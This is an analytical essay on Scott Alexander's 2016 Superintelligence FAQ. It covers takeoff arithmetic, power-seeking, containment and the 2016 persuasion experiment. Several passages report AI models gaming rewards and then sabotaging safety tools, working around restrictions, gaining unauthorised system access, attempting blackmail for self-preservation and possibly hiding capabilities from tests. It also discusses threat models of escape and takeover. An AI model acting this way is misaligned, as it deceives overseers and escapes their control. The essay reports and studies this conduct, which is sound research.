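# Scott Alexander's Superintelligence FAQ (2016) as an introduction to AI risk

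## What the FAQ is and how it came to be written

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) is a question-and-answer introduction to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence for readers who know nothing about the subject. Alexander, an American blogger, explains why some researchers think an AI much more intelligent than any person might be dangerous. He adapted most of the material (loosely, by his own account) from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The FAQ takes about 27 minutes to read.

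### The blogger, the forum and the book

"Scott Alexander" is a pseudonym. According to his entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he is a psychiatrist, born in 1984, who studied philosophy before going to medical school in Ireland. He wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020. In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, an introduction to the blog's successor, he describes Slate Star Codex as an outgrowth of "the rationalist community", by which he means a mostly online subculture of people who try to tell truth from falsehood using probability theory, cognitive science and AI.

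That community's main meeting place was LessWrong, a group blog and forum that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in March 2009. Alexander joined soon afterwards and posted there under the name Yvain. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, he moved most of his writing to Slate Star Codex around 2013, while Yudkowsky turned to fiction and the forum declined. By 2015 its activity was a fraction of what it had been. The FAQ came out in 2016, while the forum was still quiet, and a new full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017.

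Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human civilisation. In *Superintelligence* he argued, roughly, that machines may one day match people in general intelligence and could then pass them quickly. A machine far enough ahead might be able to impose its goals on everyone else, and its intelligence would not guarantee that those goals were good. People would therefore have to work out how to control such a machine before anybody built it. Earlier writing on the subject had mostly been conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said one of his objectives was to bring more attention to the idea that success in AI research might be the most important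 event in human history.

### A persuasive essay that stayed a draft

Alexander had already written about AI risk on his blog, Slate Star Codex. A commenter on one of those posts challenged him to give the short version of the case for taking it seriously, and he answered with five steps. First, humanity will eventually create human-level AI unless it destroys itself before then. Second, progress will continue to AI far above human level. Third, such AI will eventually overpower humanity so thoroughly that human survival depends on its goals. Fourth, useful research on those goals is possible now. Fifth, it would therefore be unwise to wait. The list gives no supporting arguments for readers who doubt the second or third step, and the FAQ is longest on those two.

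In September 2016 Alexander was trying to write a persuasive essay on AI risk. He knew that many already existed, and he wrote in *AI Persuasion Experiment*, a Slate Star Codex post of 22 September, that he should find out whether any were better "before pushing mine". He was also curious whether persuasive essays work at all. The post asked readers to take part in an experiment, and of the roughly three thousand who did, some read the FAQ and others read rival essays. Alexander often wrote in question-and-answer form, and one commenter on the results compared the text with his Consequentialist FAQ, an earlier primer on moral philosophy.

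The FAQ's LessWrong page is dated 20 September 2016, two days before the experiment opened. But in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), published on 24 October, Alexander still called what his readers had seen "a draft version of my own Superintelligence FAQ". A commenter who had been looking forward to sending it to sceptical friends noticed the word "draft" and asked whether to wait until Alexander had revised it.

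If Alexander did revise it, he left several errors in place. He promises three parts in the introduction, but six numbered sections follow. He dates the Go program AlphaGo's victory to April in one answer and, correctly, to March in another. He places the computer scientist Andrew Ng at Facebook, when Ng was working for the Chinese company Baidu. He defines a petaflop as a trillion operations per second, and readers on LessWrong later pointed out that it is a thousand times that. None of these errors affects the argument, but they are consistent with a text that its author meant to return to.

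The FAQ's original place of publication is harder to establish. The LessWrong date suggests that Alexander posted it there in 2016. But by then he was publishing nearly everything on his own blog, Slate Star Codex, where he hosted all the experiment's essays without their authors' names. Excerpts elsewhere online are also credited to Slate Star Codex. They contain the full phrase "village idiot" where the LessWrong text breaks off at "idio", which weakly suggests that the LessWrong version is the copy.

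The relaunch could explain the date. ChristianKl (2018), in *What happened with the Slate Star Codex import?*, recalled that the new site had begun by importing Slate Star Codex, and an imported post could easily have kept an older date. But the developers had also brought over the old forum's database, as they announced in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, so a post that Alexander had made on the old LessWrong would have reached the new one too. The earliest dated link to the FAQ's page there is in a comment of 24 December 2017, so the page was on the relaunched site by that day and had probably been there for some weeks or months. It remains unclear whether the FAQ had been posted earlier on the old forum.

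On LessWrong, the FAQ is part of *The Codex*, a collection of Alexander's essays. It comes first in the sequence *Futurism and Forecasting*, ahead of earlier pieces such as "AI Researchers On AI Risk". LessWrong's editors have since added notes to bring readers up to date, but have left Alexander's account of AI as he wrote it in 2016.

### What a reader knew about AI in 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one. Alexander notes that as late as September 2015 no computer had beaten any professional Go player on even terms. He also writes that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test, and that none had anything like people's ability to apply their intelligence across different fields.

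Warnings from famous people had nonetheless become common, and Alexander cites four near the top of the FAQ. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates said he was concerned and did not understand why others were not. Elon Musk called it humanity's greatest existential threat and gave $10 million to study the danger. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, wanted his field to make the risk a central concern. Alexander adds that DeepMind made an AI ethics board a condition of its $400 million sale to Google. He also cites a survey in which AI scientists expected human-level AI, on average, as early as 2040.

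Many informed people thought these concerns were overblown. Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison Alexander quotes and returns to. Five days after Alexander published his results, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a sceptical talk at a web conference in Zagreb, *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Few people were working on AI risk. Alexander counts three organisations with full-time research, a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars in funding.

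### The terms

Alexander's first answer defines a superintelligence as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". The word could cover a biological mind, but people mostly use it, as he does, for hypothetical future AIs.

A *takeoff* is AI's rise from below human level to far above it, and Alexander sorts takeoffs by speed. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. He illustrates it with an invented intelligence scale on which computers gain two points a year, matching rats in 2020, average humans in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. He warns that IQ does not actually work this way. In a moderate takeoff, the early progress may still take decades, but the rest takes about a year. In his example, AIs are less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. A fast, or hard, takeoff covers the whole distance in days or weeks.

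The *control problem* is how to make a superintelligence do what people would want it to do. Alexander uses the phrase only towards the end and doesn't define it, though most of the second half is about this problem. The research field that works on giving AI the goals people intend is now called *alignment*. It had no settled name in 2016, and Alexander calls it "machine goal alignment" or, colloquially, "Friendly AI".

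### Six questions

Alexander numbers his six main questions and hangs seventeen further ones beneath them. In order, they do the following work:

1. He defines superintelligence and answers the suspicion that only science-fiction readers take it seriously.
2. He asks whether it is too early to worry about machines that "aren't as smart as rats", and replies with the different speeds at which AI might improve.
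3. He considers how a single program in a computer could threaten a whole civilisation, and whether careful researchers could keep it locked up.
4. He asks why a machine that follows orders would ever turn hostile to the people who gave them.
5. He goes through the fixes that occur to most people, among them switching the machine off, testing it while it is weak and giving it a code of rules, and then describes what a good solution might look like.
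6. He turns to what people can do about the risk, and lists open research problems and the groups at work on them.

The second question has five others beneath it and the fifth has six, while the last has none. Only one question, 2.1.2.1, is at the fourth level, and the questions leading to it follow the doubts a newcomer might have. Question 2 is the complaint that it is too early to worry. Alexander concedes "maybe", but mentions that many researchers warn of a fast takeoff. Question 2.1 asks what that term means, and the answer sets out the three speeds. Question 2.1.2 then asks why anyone would expect a fast takeoff. Part of Alexander's answer is an imaginary AI that improves itself, starting in January at one breakthrough every nine days and reaching one every second by the end of March. This will sound absurd to most people, so 2.1.2.1 asks whether it is just "following an exponential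 trend line off a cliff". Alexander grants that it might be before he defends it. The next question, 2.2, is about why the speed of takeoff matters.

Nearly every question is what a doubtful reader might say next, and some are objections. In 3.1, the imagined reader points out that one human among a pack of lions, with nothing to build tools from, would fare badly, and asks why one superintelligence among humans would do any better.

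Alexander stated two aims for the text. In the FAQ itself, he offers "explanations" of Bostrom's ideas for people who have not read the book. In the post that launched the experiment, he calls what he was writing a persuasive essay. The final answer serves both aims. In it, he describes the field as tiny, says that efforts like Bostrom's book are meant to win it attention and help it grow, and directs interested readers to the websites of the three research groups.

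Alexander claims no discoveries of his own. The overall case is Bostrom's, and Alexander credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the account of why machines with very different goals might all seek power. People in AI safety now call this kind of work *distillation*, which means rewriting existing research or arguments so that more people can follow them, without adding new results. Alexander himself supplied the order of the questions, most of the jokes and many simple examples, including the lions and an AI that sets out to cure cancer and turns to nuclear missiles.

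## The FAQ's argument, step by step

The FAQ first argues that AI may go from human level to far above it too quickly for anyone to react. This step contains most of the FAQ's arithmetic and most of its mistakes. The FAQ then argues that an AI that far ahead could overpower the people who built it, and could do terrible harm without malice if they had stated its goal badly. Finally, it argues that the remedies most people think of fail, so research on better ones should start early.

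### How fast AI might improve

The FAQ illustrates a slow takeoff with an invented intelligence scale on which computers gain two points a year, so they take fifty years to get from the average human, at 100, to Einstein, at 200. Alexander then objects that this spacing is "loading the dice". Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to people, while Einstein was a product of ordinary variation and required no further evolution. Alexander therefore revises the scale to put Einstein at 100, the average person at 98, the village idiot at 90, chimpanzees at 60 and rats at 30. At the same rate, computers now get from the average person to Einstein in one year. Five years later, they are as far above Einstein as he is above the village idiot.

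The two versions differ only in spacing, which shows that the fifty-year figure came from the choice of scale. But the one-year figure also depends on a scale, and it holds only if the shifts that happened quickly in evolution are also quick to engineer. Alexander's evidence comes from only one game, Go, which has clear rules. In 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old. AlphaGo's victory came less than twenty years later, and programs took only about six months to make the final advance past the professionals. Maciej Cegłowski, in the sceptical talk on his site Idle Words, doubted that general intelligence is a single quantity and pointed out that without a definition nobody knows whether a machine could maximise it.

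Alexander's second argument is about hardware. AlphaGo ran on about half a petaflop, while China's TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, reached almost a hundred. If someone built a human-level AI on the first machine and moved it to the second, it might become more intelligent, as animals with bigger brains tend to be. Even if it didn't, it would think the same thoughts two hundred times faster. An Einstein who makes one revolutionary breakthrough every five years would then make one about every nine days (Alexander says every week).

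Alexander's definition of a petaflop is muddled, but this doesn't affect the argument, because only the ratio matters. He also writes that the "few hundred thousand years since australopithecines" were too short for evolution to invent complicated new algorithms, so it must have just enlarged the brain. This error helps his case, because australopithecines died out around two million years ago, which leaves much more time for other changes. The argument also assumes that a much faster computer is available. If the first human-level AI already fills the largest computers in the world, there is nothing two hundred times faster to move it to.

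The third argument is self-improvement. An AI as able as Einstein could work on AI instead of physics, and use each discovery to speed up its own research. In the example in the FAQ, it starts at forty breakthroughs a year, and each one makes it 10% faster. The first takes 9.1 days, the second 8.3, the third 7.5, and so on. The intervals shrink so steadily that even an endless series of them has a finite sum:

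9.1 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 9.1 × 11 ≈ 100 days

An AI that started on 1 January would therefore make infinitely many breakthroughs by about 10 April. Alexander writes that it would be making one every second by late 29 March. His dates fit a slightly different rule, in which each interval between breakthroughs is 10% shorter than the last and the intervals add up to about 91 days.

The twelve days or so matter less than Alexander's description of this growth as exponential, because it is faster than that. The curve reaches infinity on a particular day in spring, which an exponential curve never does. He defends the trend with two cases where exponential growth held, but they give it less support than it needs. One is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He says the number was about five hundred in 1965 and doubled every eighteen months, which would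 give over five trillion by 2015. The ten billion he reports for that year fits a doubling roughly every two years. The other case, the world economy, is a better match, since its doubling time fell from a thousand years to about ten. Still, he claims only that such trends are "sometimes right".

The example also tacitly assumes that every breakthrough is as easy as the one before. If each instead takes *r* times as much work as the last, each interval is *r*/1.1 times the previous one, and the intervals add up to a finite time only if *r* is below 1.1. At 1.05, the explosion still comes, after about 200 days. At exactly 1.1, the AI makes forty breakthroughs a year indefinitely, which is true exponential growth and still makes it about 45 times faster every year. At 1.2, it makes seventeen in the first year and seven in the second, and the intervals keep lengthening. Whether there is an explosion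 can therefore depend on a few percentage points in how fast breakthroughs get harder. Alexander gives no reason to expect a value on either side of 1.1, though he says that the loop would end at some physical limit.

Forecasters now try to estimate this directly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress explodes if the ratio is above one and fizzles if it is below, which is the same test in different units. He warns that the usual estimates are too high, because some algorithms help only when computing power increases, and companies have kept adding it. An AI improving its own software would have to work with roughly the computing power it already had. Davidson guesses that the correction is small, and he wants AI companies to publish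 the data that would show whether he is right.

Better algorithms have certainly contributed to AI progress. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. If efficiency counts as speed, that is about nineteen of Alexander's 10% steps a year. Both findings go against Cegłowski's 2016 argument that AI was advancing because people fed large amounts of data into simple neural networks, without radical advances in algorithms. But *r* can't be inferred from either finding, because the number of researchers and their budgets were also growing.

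Cegłowski was more accurate about the mechanism. He said that a trained network has no part that anyone can keep adjusting to make it smarter without retraining it. The self-improvement loop now under discussion does involve training, with AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successor, as Anthropic describes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This loop is much slower than a program that rewrites itself every few hours.

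Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this slower loop has begun to speed up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a more mundane explanation for faster progress in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's doubled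 in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the same.

### What a superintelligence could do

The FAQ suggests that a superintelligence might have the same kind of advantage over people that people have over lions, which are stronger and faster but are kept in zoos. One objection is that a human alone among lions would have no such advantage. Alexander replies that this human has nothing to work with, whereas the AI has a whole civilisation. It could work through people, since persuasion is a skill like any other, or through computer networks. He gives a minimum for what it could achieve by each route, using examples of people who were not superintelligent. Hitler used oratory to take over a continent, and the unknown inventor of Bitcoin became a billionaire after one post to an internet forum. But both are rare successes among the many who have tried something similar, and Hitler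 had a party and then a state behind him.

Cegłowski replied with his own animal examples: Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat Australia's emus. The cat is a weak example, because AIs and people share a language. His stronger point is that much of what looks like individual intelligence belongs to a civilisation. He said that Intel's best chip designers, left on a desert island, would need centuries before they could start making chips again. This doesn't refute Alexander, whose AI is not on an island, but it suggests that the AI would depend on people, factories and power stations for a long time.

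A reader commenting on the FAQ worried instead about people, who have a long record of killing each other, could obtain any weapon that an AI could turn on humanity, and could use AI to help. Human misuse is therefore also a danger, and perhaps an earlier one, but that doesn't make the AI safer.

Alexander argues that if careful researchers kept such a system locked up, they would have something "possibly safe but definitely useless". People would build a superintelligence to get things from it, such as a cure for cancer, and to use that cure they would have to inject millions of patients with a substance designed by a machine they didn't trust. If they never used what it gave them, other teams would still soon build their own, just as ordinary laptops could run chess programs as strong as the computer Deep Blue only about ten years after it beat the champion Garry Kasparov. Even if twenty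 teams acted responsibly, one careless team would still be a danger.

Ordinary human error is enough for this part of the argument to hold, even without a cunning machine. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in another company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

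### Harm without malice

A powerful AI is a danger only if it does something people don't want. It could do so without hating them, though many readers will assume otherwise. Alexander's FAQ illustrates this with an AI asked to cure cancer. Its programmers can't give it every step towards a cure because nobody knows them all, so they give it a final goal and leave it to find the means. To choose between plans, it needs to rank them, say by how much cancer each would remove, how soon and how surely. Killing everyone would rank above medicine on all three measures.

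The machine could understand that its programmers would be horrified, but their horror would not affect any of its goals. Alexander compares this to people using condoms even though they understand that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce.

His other example is an AI told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year. This goal is open-ended, unlike "find the first one hundred digits of pi". With its own computer, the AI can expect to calculate one trillion digits. If it spends a month getting control of a machine two hundred times faster, it can expect about 183 trillion in the remaining eleven months (Alexander rounds this to two hundred trillion). The attempt is therefore worth making if its chance of success is better than about 1 in 180, even if failure means that someone switches the AI off before it has calculated a single digit. The same reasoning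 then applies to every other computer, and to the civilisation that builds them. The Omohundro goals follow from this reasoning, since a system with almost any final goal will achieve more of it by staying in operation, keeping the goal and gaining power.

The logic is hard to fault for a machine that maximises one quantity. But although Alexander has just defined goals with an end, he does not ask whether people could stick to those, even in his answers about remedies. A defender could reply that the jobs people most want done, like curing cancer, are hard to state with a stopping point.

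Another commenter complained that the FAQ "doesn't really touch the question of agency at all". Agency here roughly means forming plans and pursuing goals of one's own. The commenter cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in *AGI safety from first principles* that an intelligent system will develop agency only if its training selects for it. The criticism is fair, since Alexander assumes a goal-pursuing machine from the start. But Ngo's argument is less reassuring now that companies train models to carry out long tasks on their own.

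Other readers doubted that a machine would take its orders so literally. One noted that AI systems can represent meanings as points in a high-dimensional space, where "cure cancer" is presumably far from killing everybody. This reader suggested penalising plans that stray too far from the command's meaning. The reply was that the early warnings assumed AI built entirely by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. A model that learns language first is different, though the warnings still apply to the reinforcement learning that developers do use.

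AI developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The known failures look rather like the ones in the warnings. In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model that had learned to cheat for reward on coding tasks went on to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. Knowing what people mean therefore does not guarantee acting on it, which was Alexander's point about contraception.

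Milder cases have occurred outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that worked around restrictions they met during a task instead of stopping. The company found minimal real-world impact. In its September study of the more serious security incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop and never concealed what they did. These findings fit the half of Alexander's account in which harm is a by-product of a narrow task, but they show none of the power-seeking in the other half.

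Models have shown something like self-preservation in tests, including attempts at blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and said that newer models no longer do it. If that is right, the models were imitating stories rather than working out what their goals required, as Omohundro's argument would suggest.

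### The easy fixes, and the hard one

The first remedy Alexander considers in the FAQ is switching the machine off. A machine built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has a reason to prevent this, because it can't calculate any while it is off. He admits that a safely contained AI could do little to stop people from switching it off, so his answer depends on the earlier claim that containment fails.

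Testing an AI while it is weak has two problems. An AI that expects to become powerful later will achieve more of its goals by behaving well now. And an AI no more capable than a person has no better way to fight cancer than ordinary research, so a safe system and a dangerous one would do the same things. Developers take at least the first problem seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than the company believes.

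The second problem affects the most careful outside judgement so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. Alexander's argument is also hard to test, because almost nothing a weak AI does could count against it. Good behaviour fits a safe system and a deceptive one equally well, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as research on how training produces goals.

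The FAQ argues that rules work no better. An AI told to cure cancer without killing anybody still has a goal that the rule obstructs. It might delete the rule, or make a copy of itself without it. If the programmers forbid both, it can look for a loophole, and it will be better at finding loopholes than they are. Stricter wording can also rule out the right solution. An AI forbidden to cause any death could not release a cure that saves a million people, because at least one of them would later commit murder. This argument assumes that the goal and the rule are separate, conflicting parts of the AI. They may not be so separate in a system that learns both in the same training.

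Alexander argues that telling a superintelligence to do what people want could fail because it may be easier for the AI to change what they want than to cure cancer. Asked whether limiting the instruction to what people want now, before any tampering, would work, he answers "Maybe" but still sees three difficulties. The idea may have a flaw too subtle for anyone to notice, and nobody knows how to write it as code. If it did work, the head of Google, or whoever else gave the orders, could tell the AI to take over the world.

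Alexander would prefer an AI that shares human morality. It would want to cure cancer for the reasons people do, and would refuse an order to launch missiles, whoever gave it. He concedes that philosophers have argued about morality for thousands of years without producing anything specific enough to program, and that cultures disagree. Asking the AI to work out the details for itself brings back the loopholes, the coding problem and the danger that a single bug would be disastrous. Such a bug would be worse than he suggests in that answer because, by his own account, a superintelligence would protect whatever goals it had, so makers who got morality slightly wrong could not fix it.

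Cegłowski found the whole project hopeless for people who "can't even build a secure webcam", and he offered this as a reason to dismiss the scenario. But anyone who accepts the earlier steps has more cause to worry if he is right.

### Why start early

Alexander agrees in the FAQ that if takeoff were slow, planning now would be as silly as worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He then imagines a hundred colonists whose number doubles every twenty years on a planet that can hold ten billion, where nobody worries until it is three-quarters full. He calculates that this happens after 458 years, with six years left before the planet is full. The correct figures are about 523 years and a little over eight (his fit a planet that holds roughly one billion), but either way the colonists have only a few years to act once they start worrying.

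Alexander's closing argument, which does not depend on speed, is that early research will have wasted little if superintelligence is centuries away and is vital if it is close. This is a good bet if the research is cheap and has some chance of being useful. He has some support for the claim that it could be useful. One of the four open problems he lists is how to train a machine by reward without teaching it to pursue the reward itself, and the 2025 Anthropic experiment examined a very similar failure.

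Cegłowski thought that worrying about superintelligence did more harm than it seemed to, because the people doing it were the ones who should have been worrying about surveillance and about who controls the machines that already exist. He also took a more general reason for distrust from Alexander himself. In an essay on "epistemic learned helplessness", Alexander recalled reading crank histories as a young man. Each one convinced him, and so did each rebuttal, until he concluded that he could not trust his own sense of being convinced. Cegłowski recommended the same caution to anyone whom very clever people had talked into fearing AI. This is a reason to give little weight to how persuasive the FAQ's argument feels, though it doesn't identify a faulty step in it.

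## Whether it changed readers' minds: the 2016 experiment

In his 2016 experiment, Alexander compared the draft FAQ with three rival essays and a placebo. Concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and most of that increase remained a month later. The FAQ was about as persuasive as the rival essays. But hardly any of the readers were new to the subject, so the result is weak evidence of how the FAQ affects newcomers, its intended audience.

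### Five essays

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander invited everybody to take part, especially people who knew nothing about AI risk, thought it was stupid or didn't care. He told them they could stop reading whenever they liked, since holding a reader's attention is part of what makes an essay persuasive. 70% reported finishing their text, and another 22% reported getting at least halfway.

The last digit of a reader's birth date decided what they read:

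- **0 or 1:** *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence*, by Tim Urban, from his popular illustrated blog Wait But Why.
- **2 or 3:** the draft of the FAQ.
- **4 or 5:** *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, by Lyle Cantor, which is more academic in style and, by his own estimate, about a fifth as long as the others.
- **6 or 7:** *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Cohen. This was the main page of a website, and Alexander left out the other pages, where Cohen answers objections.
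- **8 or 9:** *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, by the physicist Sean Carroll. It has nothing to do with AI risk and served as the placebo.

Birth dates are unrelated to opinions about AI, so the five groups should have started out alike. With the authors' names removed, about 67% of readers had no idea who had written their text, 23% had a vague guess, and 10% were fairly sure.

Alexander chose his main outcome beforehand, which prevented him from later picking whichever question gave the best result. The outcome was readers' answer, on a scale from 1 to 10, to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" About half the readers answered both before and after reading, and the rest answered only after, because Alexander worried that people who had already given a number would stick to it, or would know which number to raise if they wanted to please him. The two halves turned out to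 change in the same way, so he combined them.

A month later, in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander asked the same people to answer again without giving them anything new to read. The form at first had no option for birth dates ending in 8, which would have shut out half the placebo group, but he fixed it after the first commenter noticed.

### Half a point

Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. After the reading, all five groups had averages between 5 and 6, so no essay group's average was a full point above the placebo group's. Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that the essays did significantly better than the placebo, but that the differences among the four essays could have been due to chance.

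He also asked about five separate claims, again on a scale from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
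| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

All the increases were statistically significant. Readers most doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century and that takeoff would be fast. Alexander found this "kind of encouraging", because the case for concern doesn't strictly depend on either claim. He had expected more resistance to the idea that AI would eventually become superintelligent, or that people would lose a war against it.

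The FAQ spends most of its effort on the takeoff step, where answers to the one-year question rose by an average of 0.4 points across all readers, whichever essay they read. Alexander found little evidence that any essay beat the others on any particular step, though they emphasised different ones. He suspected that people who became more worried in general had raised all their answers. If so, the table doesn't show that readers accepted an argument step by step.

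Answers to the one-year question may also overstate how much readers doubted a fast takeoff. One commenter gave a low score even though he expected a fast takeoff, because he thought the rapid phase might begin only when AI was already well above human level. Another searched the data and found four people who gave a 10 to the questions on human-level AI this century, AI hostility and human defeat, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Those answers could be consistent if the four expected someone to try to prevent the outcome, since one question assumed "no particular efforts to avert this".

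### What the placebo group shows

A commenter called PedroS used the published data to work out how many readers each text had won over or put off:

| Text | Anti-persuaded | No change | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 7.2% | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| The FAQ | 4.5% | 32.1% | 63.4% |
| Cantor | 4.5% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| Cohen | 4.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Placebo | 5.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

By his count, 63.4% of the FAQ's readers became more concerned, but so did 50.4% of the placebo group, who read about whether the universe is a simulation. Whatever moved the placebo group (a wish to be agreeable, second thoughts, being asked twice) presumably moved the FAQ's readers as well. The FAQ's own contribution is therefore the difference, 13 percentage points, or about one reader in eight. The share who became less concerned was one point lower among the FAQ's readers than in the placebo group.

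PedroS didn't explain his method, and his figures are hard to reconcile with an average rise of only 0.5. On a scale of whole numbers, any increase is at least one point. If more than 60% moved up and only about 5% moved down, the average should have risen more, unless the few who moved down fell a long way. He may have counted answers to a different question. The comparison between groups would still hold in that case, but the percentages shouldn't be read as changes in the main score.

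The placebo also seems to have affected some readers. One thought Carroll's essay had made her slightly more sceptical by giving her a new reason to doubt that people could simulate a human-level mind. Another took it for one of the carefully chosen persuasive essays and wondered whether the case for AI risk was really so thin, before guessing that he was in the control group. If many readers reacted like this, the gap between the essays and the placebo overstates the essays' effect. A different commenter wanted a group that answered the questions twice and read nothing, which would have shown whether the placebo itself changed readers' answers.

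### Alexander's verdict on his own essay

Alexander said he had no firm results on which essay to use, but he concluded, "at the risk overinterpreting noise", that people might as well send Urban's rather than his own FAQ. He had noticed two trends: the FAQ's readers were somewhat underrepresented among people whose concern had risen by three points or more, and Cantor's readers had lost an unusual amount of their gain after a month. Some participants had also been "actively repulsed" by Cohen's essay.

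One commenter congratulated Alexander on scoring better than Urban, whose essay was already a great success. Alexander replied that he had done insignificantly better on one measure and worse on others, "in a community of people heavily selected for liking my writing".

His modesty seems right, but the evidence supports the recommendation no better than the congratulations. Another commenter suggested that large jumps matter if only very worried people go on to act, but the experiment didn't measure what anybody did. On PedroS's figures, Urban's essay also put off the largest share of readers, 7.2% against the FAQ's 4.5%, though that may be chance too. Someone choosing between the two essays in 2016 could reasonably have ignored the experiment and picked the one that better suited the friend they had in mind.

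### How long it lasted

After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and each of the four essay groups was still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. In a reply to a commenter, Alexander described a rise of roughly 0.5 points followed by a drop of roughly 0.2.

That commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, a loss of about 35%. He asked whether people who disliked the topic had stayed away, and whether their absence could account for the whole effect. Alexander replied that the rise had happened within the first session, before anyone could drop out. This answers whether concern rose at all, but dropout could still have inflated the two-thirds figure. If the least persuaded readers were the most likely to leave, concern would seem to last longer than it did. The placebo group corrects for this only if the same sorts of people left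 every group.

### Few of the readers were newcomers

Alexander wanted to learn which essay was best at convincing newcomers, but only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well. That 2% is about seventy people. About fifteen of them would have read the FAQ, and only half of those would have given a score beforehand.

The readers closest to newcomers were the 38%, about a thousand people, who reported "a little familiarity". Their concern rose by 0.8 points. Alexander judged that this was not very different from the average of 0.5, given the smaller sample, and wrote that their minds had changed no more than those of better-informed readers. But the average includes these same people, which means that concern among the other 62% rose by only about 0.3. Readers who knew less about AI also tended to be less concerned at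 the start, so their concern had more room to rise.

A much smaller study a decade later found the same pattern. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard where Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the fifteen with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The size of the overall rise means little, because the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares was both speaker and co-author. These problems don't as easily explain the difference between newcomers and experts,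 though people with no settled view may also be more likely to answer out of politeness. Even here, only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject before.

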